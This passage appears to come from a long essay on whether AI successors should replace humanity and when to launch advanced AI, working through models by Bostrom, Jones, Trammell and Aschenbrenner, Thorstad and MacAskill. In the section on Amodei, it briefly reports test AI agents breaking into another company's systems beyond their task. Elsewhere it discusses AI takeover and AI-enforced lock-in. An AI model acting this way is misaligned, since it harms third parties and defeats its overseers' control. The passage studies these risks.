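Danaher doesn't think people need to stop having children. He suggests that humans and artificial offspring could both carry on our projects, which would give present people most of the benefits he describes at a much lower risk.

Shared goods can also be negative. Handfield points out that if our descendants committed terrible injustices or smashed the art we had left them, their behaviour might make our lives go worse. He also mentions that future people might live well but have a culture we would find hateful. We would then have reasons of our own to want them not to exist, even though the world would be better with them in it. He considers this improbable because culture rarely changes so sharply from one generation to the next. But an artificial generation could be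 that different from its makers.

Handfield worries more about the opposite conflict. In about five billion years the Sun will swell into a red giant, and Earth will be too hot to live on long before that. Even people who escape to other stars will eventually run out of habitable places, and from some point on, every generation will have wretched lives. It would be better for those generations not to exist, but the people alive at the time will badly want someone to carry on their projects. Handfield thinks they may need great moral courage to let the species end. His argument supports ending it only once future lives would no longer be worth living.

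### Taking the human side

Shiller compares attachment to our own species with bias in favour of our own sex or race. Bernard Williams rejected this comparison in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published posthumously in 2006. Racists usually offer reasons for their preferences, such as claims about intelligence or character, that turn out to be false or irrelevant. People who rescue someone because he is a human being aren't claiming that humans are more important to the universe. Williams thought the universe had no point of view from which anything was important, and that we can only decide what matters from a human point of view.

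Williams imagined that wise and benevolent aliens came to Earth and concluded, after fair consideration, that things would go better without us. If some humans were persuaded and sided with the aliens, he thought the only question left to ask them would be "Which side are you on?"

Loyalty like this explains why someone might resist replacement even if every number in the table were correct. It resembles Cohen's wish to keep valuable things that already exist, but it is loyalty to a group. It is also dangerous, because soldiers in unjust wars have been asked the same question. And if people may defend their place in the world simply because it is theirs, conscious machines could defend their own place for the same reason. Williams's argument works best as a defence against being pushed aside, and would be a poor justification for mistreating artificial minds that already existed.

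Some people care no more about humans 10,000 years from now than about a civilisation of machines, because they expect both to be equally foreign. For them, "our side" means the people alive today and perhaps their grandchildren.

Opponents of replacement sometimes compare it to clearing a forest and putting up plastic trees that are greener than real ones and rustle more pleasantly. They argue that any list of what we like about forests, however careful, will leave something out. Defenders reply that plastic trees are obviously worse, and that we should imagine a forest that really is better, with taller trees, more animals and no ticks. Many people would be delighted to have such a forest somewhere, but much less willing to cut down every existing forest to make room for it, especially if they had only the seller's description of it.

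### Who would have to agree

People could lose control of the world without ceasing to exist. An AI might make all the important decisions while billions of humans lived comfortably. Alternatively, humans might disappear and leave only machines to enjoy or suffer anything. On the total view, control matters only for its effects on welfare, so rule by an AI might be acceptable if it governed well. People who value making their own choices would still object. But people who gave up control and could still take it back could change their minds, which nobody can do after extinction.

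How humans disappeared would also matter. Émile Torres opposes plans to replace humanity with digital beings, but holds that human extinction would be bad mainly because of the suffering and early deaths it would involve. On this view, there would be little or nothing wrong with everyone freely deciding to have no children, but machines killing eight billion people would be the worst possible catastrophe, no matter how happy the machines were afterwards.

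Shiller wants humanity to die out freely and peacefully, but that would be very hard to achieve. Suppose 99% of people agreed to have no children and the other 1%, about 80 million, had four per couple. Their numbers would double with each generation, bringing the population back to eight billion in less than seven generations, or under 200 years. Voluntary extinction would therefore require almost everyone to agree, and any descendants to keep agreeing.

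Economic pressure could cause humanity to die out without its agreement. If landowners and governments gave more and more land and energy to artificial minds because the minds used them more efficiently, food and housing could become so expensive that people who wanted children couldn't afford to have any. These people wouldn't have consented to extinction, even though nobody had forced them to stop having children.

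Shiller says that people may have a right to decide what kind of children to have, and he allows for small human communities to remain. If these communities are free to grow as large as their members wish, humans and their successors will have to share the planet. Otherwise, somebody will have to stop people from having children.

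## Earlier benefits or lower risk

People today can try to help their successors, whether humans, machines or both, in two ways. They can develop powerful technology quickly, so that everyone enjoys its benefits sooner, or more slowly, to reduce the chance that it kills everyone first. The two aims conflict because safety work takes time.

### How much safer a delay must make us

Suppose a new technology provides one unit of benefit a year from its arrival until a date H years from now. If people launch it today, there is a probability p that it causes a catastrophe and nobody gets anything, so the expected benefit is (1 − p) × H. If they wait a year, they lose one year of benefits but the probability of catastrophe falls to p′. The expected benefit is then (1 − p′) × (H − 1). Waiting is better when

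(1 − p′)/(1 − p) > H/(H − 1)

This is the same as saying that the cut in risk, p − p′, must be greater than (1 − p)/(H − 1). If the risk today is 10%, the results are:

| Years until the benefits end | Cut in risk that justifies a one-year delay | Longest delay worth accepting to remove the whole risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.8 percentage points | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 0.09 points | 100 years |
| 1 million | 0.00009 points | 100,000 years |
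| 1 billion | 0.00000009 points | 100 million years |

A catastrophe would end all future benefits, while a one-year delay loses only one year of them, however long the future is. So the longer our descendants could last, the stronger the case for caution. This is awkward for anyone who accepts step 5, that what matters is the good of those who come after us, and concludes that people should worry less about catastrophe. Someone who agrees with Riedener that we owe less to very strange descendants might choose a shorter horizon. But even over a thousand years, cutting the risk of catastrophe by less than a tenth of a percentage point would justify waiting a year.

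The calculation assumes that the benefit is the same every year. If it started at zero and rose steadily, people would lose the year with the largest benefit by waiting, and the cut required over 50 years would double to about 3.7 points. The calculation also assumes that life before the technology arrives is worth nothing. But people who wait are sure of one more ordinary year. If that year is worth half as much as a year with the technology, the required cut falls from 1.8 points to about 0.8.

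### Danger while waiting

The formula also leaves out other dangers, such as nuclear war, that could kill everyone during the delay. If the yearly chance of such a catastrophe is q and the new technology would end that danger, waiting is better only if (1 − q)(1 − p′)(H − 1) > (1 − p)H.

If q is 0.1%, the cut required over 50 years rises only from 1.8 points to 1.9, but the cut required over a million years rises a thousandfold, from 0.00009 points to 0.09. Natural disasters alone would only about double the million-year figure, even at Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year. Other dangers are a reason to hurry only if the technology would remove them. If nuclear weapons would be just as dangerous afterwards, they threaten the future equally whether people hurry or wait.

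Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) uses this trade-off to find the best time to launch artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In the model, waiting is better as long as safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion each year than the background danger lowers the chance of surviving until then. Suppose the background danger is 0.1% a year, the risk from AI starts at 10%, and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. The best time to launch is then a little over 30 years away, when the risk from AI has fallen to about 2%.

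Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that selfish developers should be willing to take bigger gambles, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the risk. A company that would hold back at a risk of 40% might go ahead if a new technique reduced it to 20%.

### Counting every future life

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated the loss from delay on a far larger scale. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the huge group of galaxies that includes ours, has about ten trillion stars. If ten billion humans could live around each star, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers powered by the stars could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

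Bostrom concluded that reducing risk matters more than speed, even though this argument seems to favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. He calculated that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The break-even formula gives about the same answer for a future of a billion years. For utilitarians who hold the total view, he reduced ethics to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

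Bostrom assumed that future lives would be worth living and that each would count equally, no matter when it was lived or how many others there were. He thought his conclusion could still hold if later lives counted somewhat less. The conclusion doesn't follow for someone like Bramble, who thinks that adding happy lives has no value in itself.

Bostrom expected people with a person-affecting view to rank safety and speed differently. If none of the six billion people then alive could live long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction would shorten their lives by about 40 years on average. He considered this a terrible loss, but comparable to the losses from poverty and disease. But if there was even a 1% chance that some of them could live long enough, they might have an enormous amount to gain. They would want the technology to be safe, but also to arrive before they died of old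 age.

### Those who will die waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the interests of people now alive. He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison between superintelligence and Russian roulette, since about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligent AI might cure most of what kills them.

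His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, or about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

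(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who discount future years by 3% annually. With a yearly death rate of 1 in 40, the rest of life is worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03) ≈ 18.2 times as much as next year, and with a death rate of 0.07%, it is worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03) ≈ 32.6 times as much. The limit then falls to about 44%. People may also value extra years less the more they already have. Bostrom observes that few would flip a coin to decide whether to double their remaining lifespan or die immediately.

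Most people would also rather wait for a safer operation than choose between having it now and never having it. When Bostrom assumes that the risk falls over time, the best delay is usually only a few years, though it can be much longer if the initial risk is high. The best delay is longest when safety work moves at a moderate pace, because waiting soon brings little further benefit if the work is very quick, and people die waiting for small improvements if it is very slow.

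The two moral views lead to very different launch times in the example where safety work removes a twentieth of the remaining risk each year. Someone trying to protect humanity's whole future from a background danger of 0.1% a year should wait until the risk from AI is about 2%. If the aim is instead to maximise the life expectancy of people now alive, using Bostrom's death rates, the launch should come sooner, when the risk is about 32%, because a person is much more likely to die in any given year than humanity is.

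Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they have the actual system to study, so in many of his models the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests during the pause suggest that the system is dangerous, the pause should be longer.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. A later date suits a healthy 20-year-old better than a dying 80-year-old, who may not live to see it. People who are poor or miserable have less to lose if the launch goes badly, so Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst off would usually favour an earlier date.

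The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called the position abhorrent. In *Full speed ahead*, he treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI in circumstances that are already dangerous. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one reader expected people to cite its calculations to support a vague feeling that acceleration is good. Another objected that the simplest model would seem to justify killing 97% of people to extend the lives of 3%. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy would rise and leaves out much else that matters. He also said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thought it might be part of a more plausible view.

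### What higher incomes are worth

The economist Charles Jones measures the benefits of AI mainly by how much richer it makes people. His working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) begins with an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, a risk figure he made up for illustration. Society chooses how many years to run the AI. After that, consumption stays at its new level and there is no further danger.

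Americans consume about $40,000 each a year, and economists value a year of life at about $250,000, or about six years' consumption. A 1% chance of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption, so it makes sense to keep the AI running, but not forever. As people get richer, extra spending matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should stop running it when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the harm from the risk then equals the benefit from the growth.

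How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so society should run the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer at a one in three risk of extinction. When γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so society should run the AI for four and a half years, making people 57% richer at a 4% risk. If the yearly danger were 2%, it would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption from the start, and society should switch the AI off immediately for either value of γ.

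In his second model, Jones considers a single gamble on adopting AI, with all the danger at the start. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking for each kind of reward. Doubling lifespans means raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
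| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now. If incomes would otherwise never rise, that gain would justify a risk of at most one in seven. But Jones assumes incomes would rise by 2% a year without AI, and with his other assumptions this halves the limit to about 7%.

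Longer lives change the answer because they don't lose value in the way that extra wealth does. Someone who is already rich gains little from another yacht but a great deal from another healthy decade.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. With γ = 2, infinite consumption and unchanged lifespans, Jones finds that discounting the future less reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If lifespans also double, discounting less raises it from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation gains too. In his simplest illustration, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they all live. A utilitarian who didn't discount the future at all would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for this.

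This only seems to contradict Bostrom's 2003 conclusion that safety comes first, because Jones is asking whether to take a gamble now or never. If people could get the same medicine a century later at a much lower risk, waiting would lose hardly any of the benefit over a very long future. Jones accepts that it may be best to delay until the risk can't fall any further. In a post also called *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Tom Houlden added the option of pausing to the model. After he corrected an error in his code in August 2025, a pause was the best choice in some of his cases.

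Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that losing the whole human future is far worse would set lower limits than those in the table.

Society could also spend money to reduce the danger. Jones uses a figure of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, or two and a half years of consumption. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) lists a later paper of his on how much to spend.

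### Getting through danger faster

Economists have also argued that going faster could be safer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) distinguishes state risk, which comes from living with a technology such as nuclear weapons, from transition risk, which comes from developing new technologies.

Suppose the world has to pass through a stage of technology with a state risk of 1% a year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the chance of surviving it is about 61%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance is about 78%. If progress stops and the world stays there for 500 years, the chance is below 1%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that returning to the technology of 1924 would probably make us repeat the nuclear standoffs of the past century. If no later stage is ever safe enough, catastrophe will eventually come at any speed, so going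 faster can't make long-term survival less likely.

The argument is hopeful only if later stages are safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect them to be, because safety is partly a luxury. Poor societies accept dangerous technology for the sake of growth, but as they get richer, they have less use for extra consumption and can afford more protection. Risk might therefore rise and then fall, as some economists think pollution does. People who expect a better future also have more to protect, so the prospect of faster growth can make them more careful now. In an early version of the paper, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe might still be unavoidable if danger grew quickly with the economy and research became much less productive.

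*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that it may be unwise to hurry if we are still far from the most dangerous stage and the danger there is very high. In the model, going through that stage faster is always safer, but stopping before it may be better for a long time. If the present danger were 0.01% a year and the stage ahead carried a total risk of 50%, the world could stay where it was for almost 7,000 years before the cumulative risk reached 50%. Stopping is therefore the better plan for the next thousand years, but not for the next million.

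Transition risk is different because it comes from each step taken, so going faster doesn't by itself reduce it. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter post in favour of speed, says that if safe AI takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to danger. If the danger is 2% a year, hurrying does reduce the total risk, from 33% to 10%. But if the danger is 2% per step, the total is 18% at either speed, and it rises to 34% if hurrying makes each step twice as dangerous.

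In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, takes this as a case against pausing AI. But their result is about speeding up all technology together, including the technology that protects us. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that encouraging vaccines while discouraging research that helps people engineer diseases may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything.

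They also give an example in which speeding up technology is fatal. The yearly danger is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x = (1 + t)⁻² falls over t years as safety measures improve at a fixed pace. If A = (1 + t)^0.5, the danger over all future years adds up to 2, and the chance of surviving for ever is e⁻² ≈ 14%. If A grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, the total has no limit and catastrophe is certain. Slowing AI while safety research continues would be an attempt to move from the second case to the first. Their general result counts against such a plan only if the plan also slowed safety research or prolonged some other danger that AI would have ended.

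### A year or two more

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for this kind of slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believes even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

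Suppose a two-year delay would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. By the break-even formula, the delay would be worthwhile for anyone with a horizon of more than 38 years. Counting deaths also favours the delay. About 124 million people would die in those two years, and AI could have saved at most that many. Cutting the risk to eight billion people by five points would prevent 400 million deaths on average. But if the delay cut the risk by only one point, it would prevent 80 million deaths on average, and people who cared only about those now alive might reasonably object.

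Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which could make progress much faster. And in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, although this was not part of their task. Amodei considered the 2023 call for a pause premature. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that he compared studying AI's dangers at that time to learning human psychology from bacteria. Bostrom likewise expects a pause to be most useful once researchers have the right systems to study.

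Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then having democratic countries agree on limits, and finally seeking a global agreement. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but governments did not. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

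Trump's objection isn't only about national pride, because a delay can increase the risk if a less careful rival takes the lead. Suppose one company would launch at a 10% risk of catastrophe and its rival at 30%. By waiting, the first company could reduce its risk to 5%, but the rival might then launch first. If the chance of that were above 20%, waiting would increase the total risk. Amodei accepts part of this point and says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips, which may be hard to combine with asking for its cooperation.

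Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. It might push research into secret or military projects, let computing power build up until progress resumed all at once, or become permanent. If there were a 1% chance that people never lifted the pause, the pause would have to cut a 10% risk by an extra 0.9 percentage points to make up for this, however long the future was.

Other critics thought Amodei was asking for far too little, especially after he published a second essay on 30 November. The essay proposed laws requiring risk assessments, testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. As a first step, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each of its most advanced models before using it in research on making AI more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through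 fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. If runaway self-improvement took six generations of models, which Häggström considers optimistic, the waiting periods would add up to 84 days.

In the second essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that researchers are only a year or two away from knowing how to make superintelligence safe. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If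 that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

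## A better future or a more certain one

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long people should wait for safer AI, but both assume that the future is worth waiting for. Survival doesn't guarantee a good future, because our descendants might last a billion years and waste most of that time. Anyone who wants to help them can try to make their existence more likely, or try to improve their lives if they do exist.

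The best argument for putting descendants' lives ahead of guarding against catastrophe comes from the philosopher William MacAskill. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he argues that helping to bring about a truly great future may be about as important as preventing catastrophe. His argument doesn't depend on whether humanity is a transient pattern.

### Survival times quality

MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, reduce the problem to two numbers. S is the probability that nothing this century destroys nearly all of the future's value, as extinction or a takeover by AI with worthless goals would. F is the expected value of the future if people avoid that, on a scale where extinction without successors is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. Thriving successors would count as survival, because S depends on what the future is worth and not on which species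 lives in it. The expected value of the future is then

S × F + (1 − S) × 0 = S × F

This leaves out the chance of surviving later centuries, which they assume nobody today can change.

A small rise in quality, ΔF, adds S·ΔF to the expected value, and a small rise in the chance of survival, ΔS, adds F·ΔS. MacAskill thinks S is above 80% and F is below 10%. If they are exactly 80% and 10%, raising F by one percentage point adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, while raising S by one point adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, an eighth as much.

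Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Making the future as good as it could be, without changing the risk, would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

MacAskill's arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the gain from solving both problems together. The expected value is now 0.08, which is 0.92 below the maximum. Removing the risk of catastrophe alone would add 0.02, and raising F to 1 alone would add 0.72, for a total of 0.74. The remaining 0.18 appears only if people do both. Once F is 1, removing the 20% risk is worth 0.2, ten times as much as before. Someone who expects our descendants to live very well therefore has more reason to worry about catastrophe.

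The comparison also depends heavily on the starting numbers. In the table below, MacAskill and Trammell consider the first, third and fourth rows to be a reasonable range, and the last row is for someone much more easily satisfied.

| S | F | Value of one point of F compared with one point of S | Value of perfecting F compared with perfecting S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
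| 80% | 10% | 8 times | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 19 times | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 99 times | 9,801 times |
| 80% | 90% | 0.9 times | 0.4 times |

MacAskill's F is low because he sets the top of his scale very high. He says people asked to describe utopia might describe a society like ours without its worst flaws. He thinks the step from today's world to that utopia might be tiny compared with the step from there to the best feasible future. This is easy to believe on the total view, since a civilisation that fills one galaxy with happy lives could perhaps have filled billions. But someone who thinks a peaceful and happy Earth would be most of what anyone could hope for might put F at 90%, and would then give priority to survival.

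### Where effort does most good

The smaller problem can be the better one to work on, because people may be able to do very little about the larger one. With MacAskill's numbers, improving the future is better than protecting it only if the gain in F is more than an eighth of the gain in S that protection would bring. For example, adding one point to S is worth 0.001, which is more than the 0.0008 from adding a tenth of a point to F.

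MacAskill and Trammell guess that quality is 10 to 100 times harder to improve than survival. They also guess that it receives 10 to 100 times less money and skilled work, which leaves more of the easy progress still to be made, since the first people to work on a problem can usually make the easiest progress. They therefore treat the two factors as cancelling out. But if quality were only 10 times as neglected and 100 times as hard to improve, the advantage of 36 would fall to 3.6, and another tenfold error in the same direction would reverse it.

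Preventing catastrophe has the advantage that nearly everyone wants to survive. MacAskill and Trammell calculate that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills them all, based on the $10 million that the US government typically assigns to a life. Few people would pay anything to ensure that distant galaxies are put to good use. A single country can also stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, whereas rights for artificial minds or rules about who owns other star systems would need laws and probably treaties.

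But work against AI takeover looked just as hopeless a decade ago, and dozens of organisations now do it. To improve the future, MacAskill suggests preventing small groups from seizing power, giving AI good values that it can reflect on, and deciding carefully about space and the rights of digital minds. He warns in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), another essay in the series, that his proposals "aren't deeply vetted".

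Survival may also be worth less than F × ΔS. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%, as before. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 38/(38 + 2) = 95% chance that the world is badly run. Its expected quality is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, so preventing the catastrophe did about a fifth as much good as it seemed to.

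MacAskill and Trammell mention an opposing argument, which they find less convincing. If a given amount of computing power can produce far more intelligence than we realise, AI is more dangerous, but the same computers could also create more value in a future that goes well. Neither argument affects the value of saving the people alive at the time.

### Making an improvement last

Most improvements fade. Suppose a reform makes the next century 1% better and loses a tenth of its remaining effect every century after that. The total benefit is 0.01 + 0.009 + 0.0081 + … = 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, or a tenth of one century's value, however long people last. If the effect never faded and people lasted another million years, the reform would be worth 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 centuries' value, a thousand times as much.

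Critics of MacAskill think that the effects of almost everything people do today will fade in this way, and that extinction is the exception because nobody can undo it. He replies in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that other events could be as lasting. Such an event must come at a point where history could easily have gone differently, and its effects must last for a good part of civilisation's lifetime and change how good we should expect the distant future to be.

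Values and institutions have rarely lasted that long, because even the most powerful rulers die, can't fully control what the next generation believes, and face rivals and new inventions. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove all these obstacles. A world government could write a constitution, train an AI to enforce it, and put that AI in charge of every robot soldier and police officer. It could store copies of the AI in many places and occasionally start up the original to check that later versions still obeyed the same rules. A dictator could copy his mind and staff the government, the police and the army with the copies. If he could also design the other citizens to approve of him, he might not need to spy on them.

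Space settlement could have a similar effect without a dictator. If a star system is much easier to defend than to capture, its first settlers may be able to keep it for as long as the star lasts.

A group could secure permanent power in stages. A government sure of ten years in office, for example, could use them to secure another 20, and use those to secure 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover.

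*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that reducing the range of possible futures needn't change their expected value. If people became immortal, for example, they might cling to their prejudices, or they might learn from their mistakes and become far wiser than anyone has been. The objection is serious because people can't raise F by making something permanent unless they can tell whether it is good.

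Tyranny is an easier case to judge, and many of MacAskill's examples are things to prevent. But Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a world tyranny that nobody can overthrow, so preventing one would both improve our descendants' lives and avert a catastrophe.

MacAskill hopes for what he calls "viatopia", a society that has little risk of catastrophe, keeps many futures open and makes big decisions after careful thought. It need not know yet what the best future would be, and he doesn't want anyone to fix a particular ideal in place. The same reason for keeping choices open supports waiting before replacing humanity, but here it applies to human institutions.

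In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that it is much easier to do great harm than great good, which is a reason to doubt that good influence will last as well as bad. Most drivers could kill several people today, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. Someone who rescues a child is only partly responsible for the good decades that follow, because many other things have to go right, whereas a murderer takes all those decades away. Similarly, every generation has to maintain its institutions, and any generation can wreck them. Persson and Savulescu want people to become more moral, through drugs or genetic changes if necessary, before their weapons and their effects on the climate ruin them. If that could be done safely, it would raise both S and F.

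### What one safer century is worth

Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend it by comparing what money can do now with what it might do for later generations. Mosquito nets save a life for about $4,000, so a billion dollars spent on them would save about 250,000 people if the cost stayed the same.

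The smallest future listed in "The Case for Strong Longtermism" contains 10¹⁴ lives, which is ten billion people a century for a million years. The largest, in which digital minds spread across the Milky Way, contains 10⁴⁵. These totals include any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, even artificial ones, so they are no smaller if humanity is a transient pattern.

If 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake and each counts as much as a life saved today, a billion dollars spent on preventing extinction does more good than the nets if it cuts the risk by more than 250,000/10¹⁴, or 2.5 in a billion. It would be hard to show whether any given project achieves so small a cut.

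This calculation assumes that people who survive the present danger will go on to have the whole long future. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, challenges that assumption in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose each century that people survive is worth v, and every century carries the same risk r of a catastrophe that ends everything. The expected value of the future is

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

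With a risk of 20% a century, this comes to only four centuries' worth of value. People who get through the present century gain v for that century and then face the same prospects again, so survival is worth v + V = v/r to them. Now suppose a safety programme removes a fraction f of this century's risk. The chance of surviving the century rises by f·r, and the programme is worth

f·r × v/r = f·v

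The risk r cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether that risk was 20% or 1%. When the risk is higher, the programme removes more of it, but the future it protects is shorter. Removing all of this century's risk is worth at most one century.

If ten billion people live in each century, spending a billion dollars would have to remove one part in 40,000 of this century's risk to do as much good as the nets. If the risk is 20%, that is an absolute cut of 5 in a million, 2,000 times the cut required before. Governments might still be able to achieve this for a billion dollars. Thorstad's model therefore weakens the case based on astronomical numbers more than it weakens the ordinary case for safety.

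The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for a while and then falls permanently to 0.1%. The table shows the value of halving this century's risk.

| How long the 20% risk lasts | Value of halving this century's risk |
|---|---|
| This century only | 100 centuries |
| 2 centuries | 80 centuries |
| 5 centuries | 41 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 14 centuries |
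| 20 centuries | 1.9 centuries |
| For ever | Half a century |

So people who expect an enormous benefit from safety work must also expect the danger to fall sharply and fairly soon. Natural hazards wouldn't prevent this, since Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the risk from them at no more than about 0.01% a century. But the danger from weapons and machines would have to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to as people become richer and spend more on protection, but Thorstad doubts that the arguments for such a large fall are strong enough. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, though perhaps not against a hostile AI that could follow people there.

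Safety measures also do far more good if they last. In Thorstad's model, cutting the risk from 20% to 10% in every century would lengthen the expected future by five centuries, from four to nine. Making the same cut just once would add only half a century.

The same model can compare making the future safer with making it better. If the risk were 20% a century, a reform that made every future century 10% better would be worth 0.4 centuries, slightly less than halving this century's risk. If the risk were 1% a century, the same reform would be worth 9.9 centuries, almost 20 times as much as halving this century's risk. Lasting improvements are therefore most valuable to people who are already fairly safe, as MacAskill's table also shows.

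### Whether the future will be good

If F is negative, raising S lowers the expected value of the future. Suppose survivors have a 70% chance of creating a future worth 40 units and a 30% chance of creating one worth −100. The average is 28 − 30 = −2. With these numbers, people who care only about total welfare would have no reason to want humanity to last, though they would still have reason to improve whatever future comes.

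Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, ask whether the future's expected value is above zero. They first imagine today's world spreading through space unchanged. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but farmed animals outnumber us, and most of them live on factory farms in conditions that probably make their lives worse than no life at all. Wild animals are far more numerous, and many die in pain soon after birth.

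Whether the total is positive depends on how much animals count. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model gave a positive total when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, but a negative one when they used the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a person counts for a millionth as much as a person on the first method and a thousandth as much on the second. They admit that changing other assumptions could also reverse the result, and they don't claim to know whether such a future would be good.

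A more hopeful argument is that future beings are very unlikely to value exactly what we think is bad. They may value the same things as we do after careful thought, or things we don't care about either way. Hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. If powerful beings shape the universe to suit themselves, we should therefore expect them to create more good than bad on purpose.

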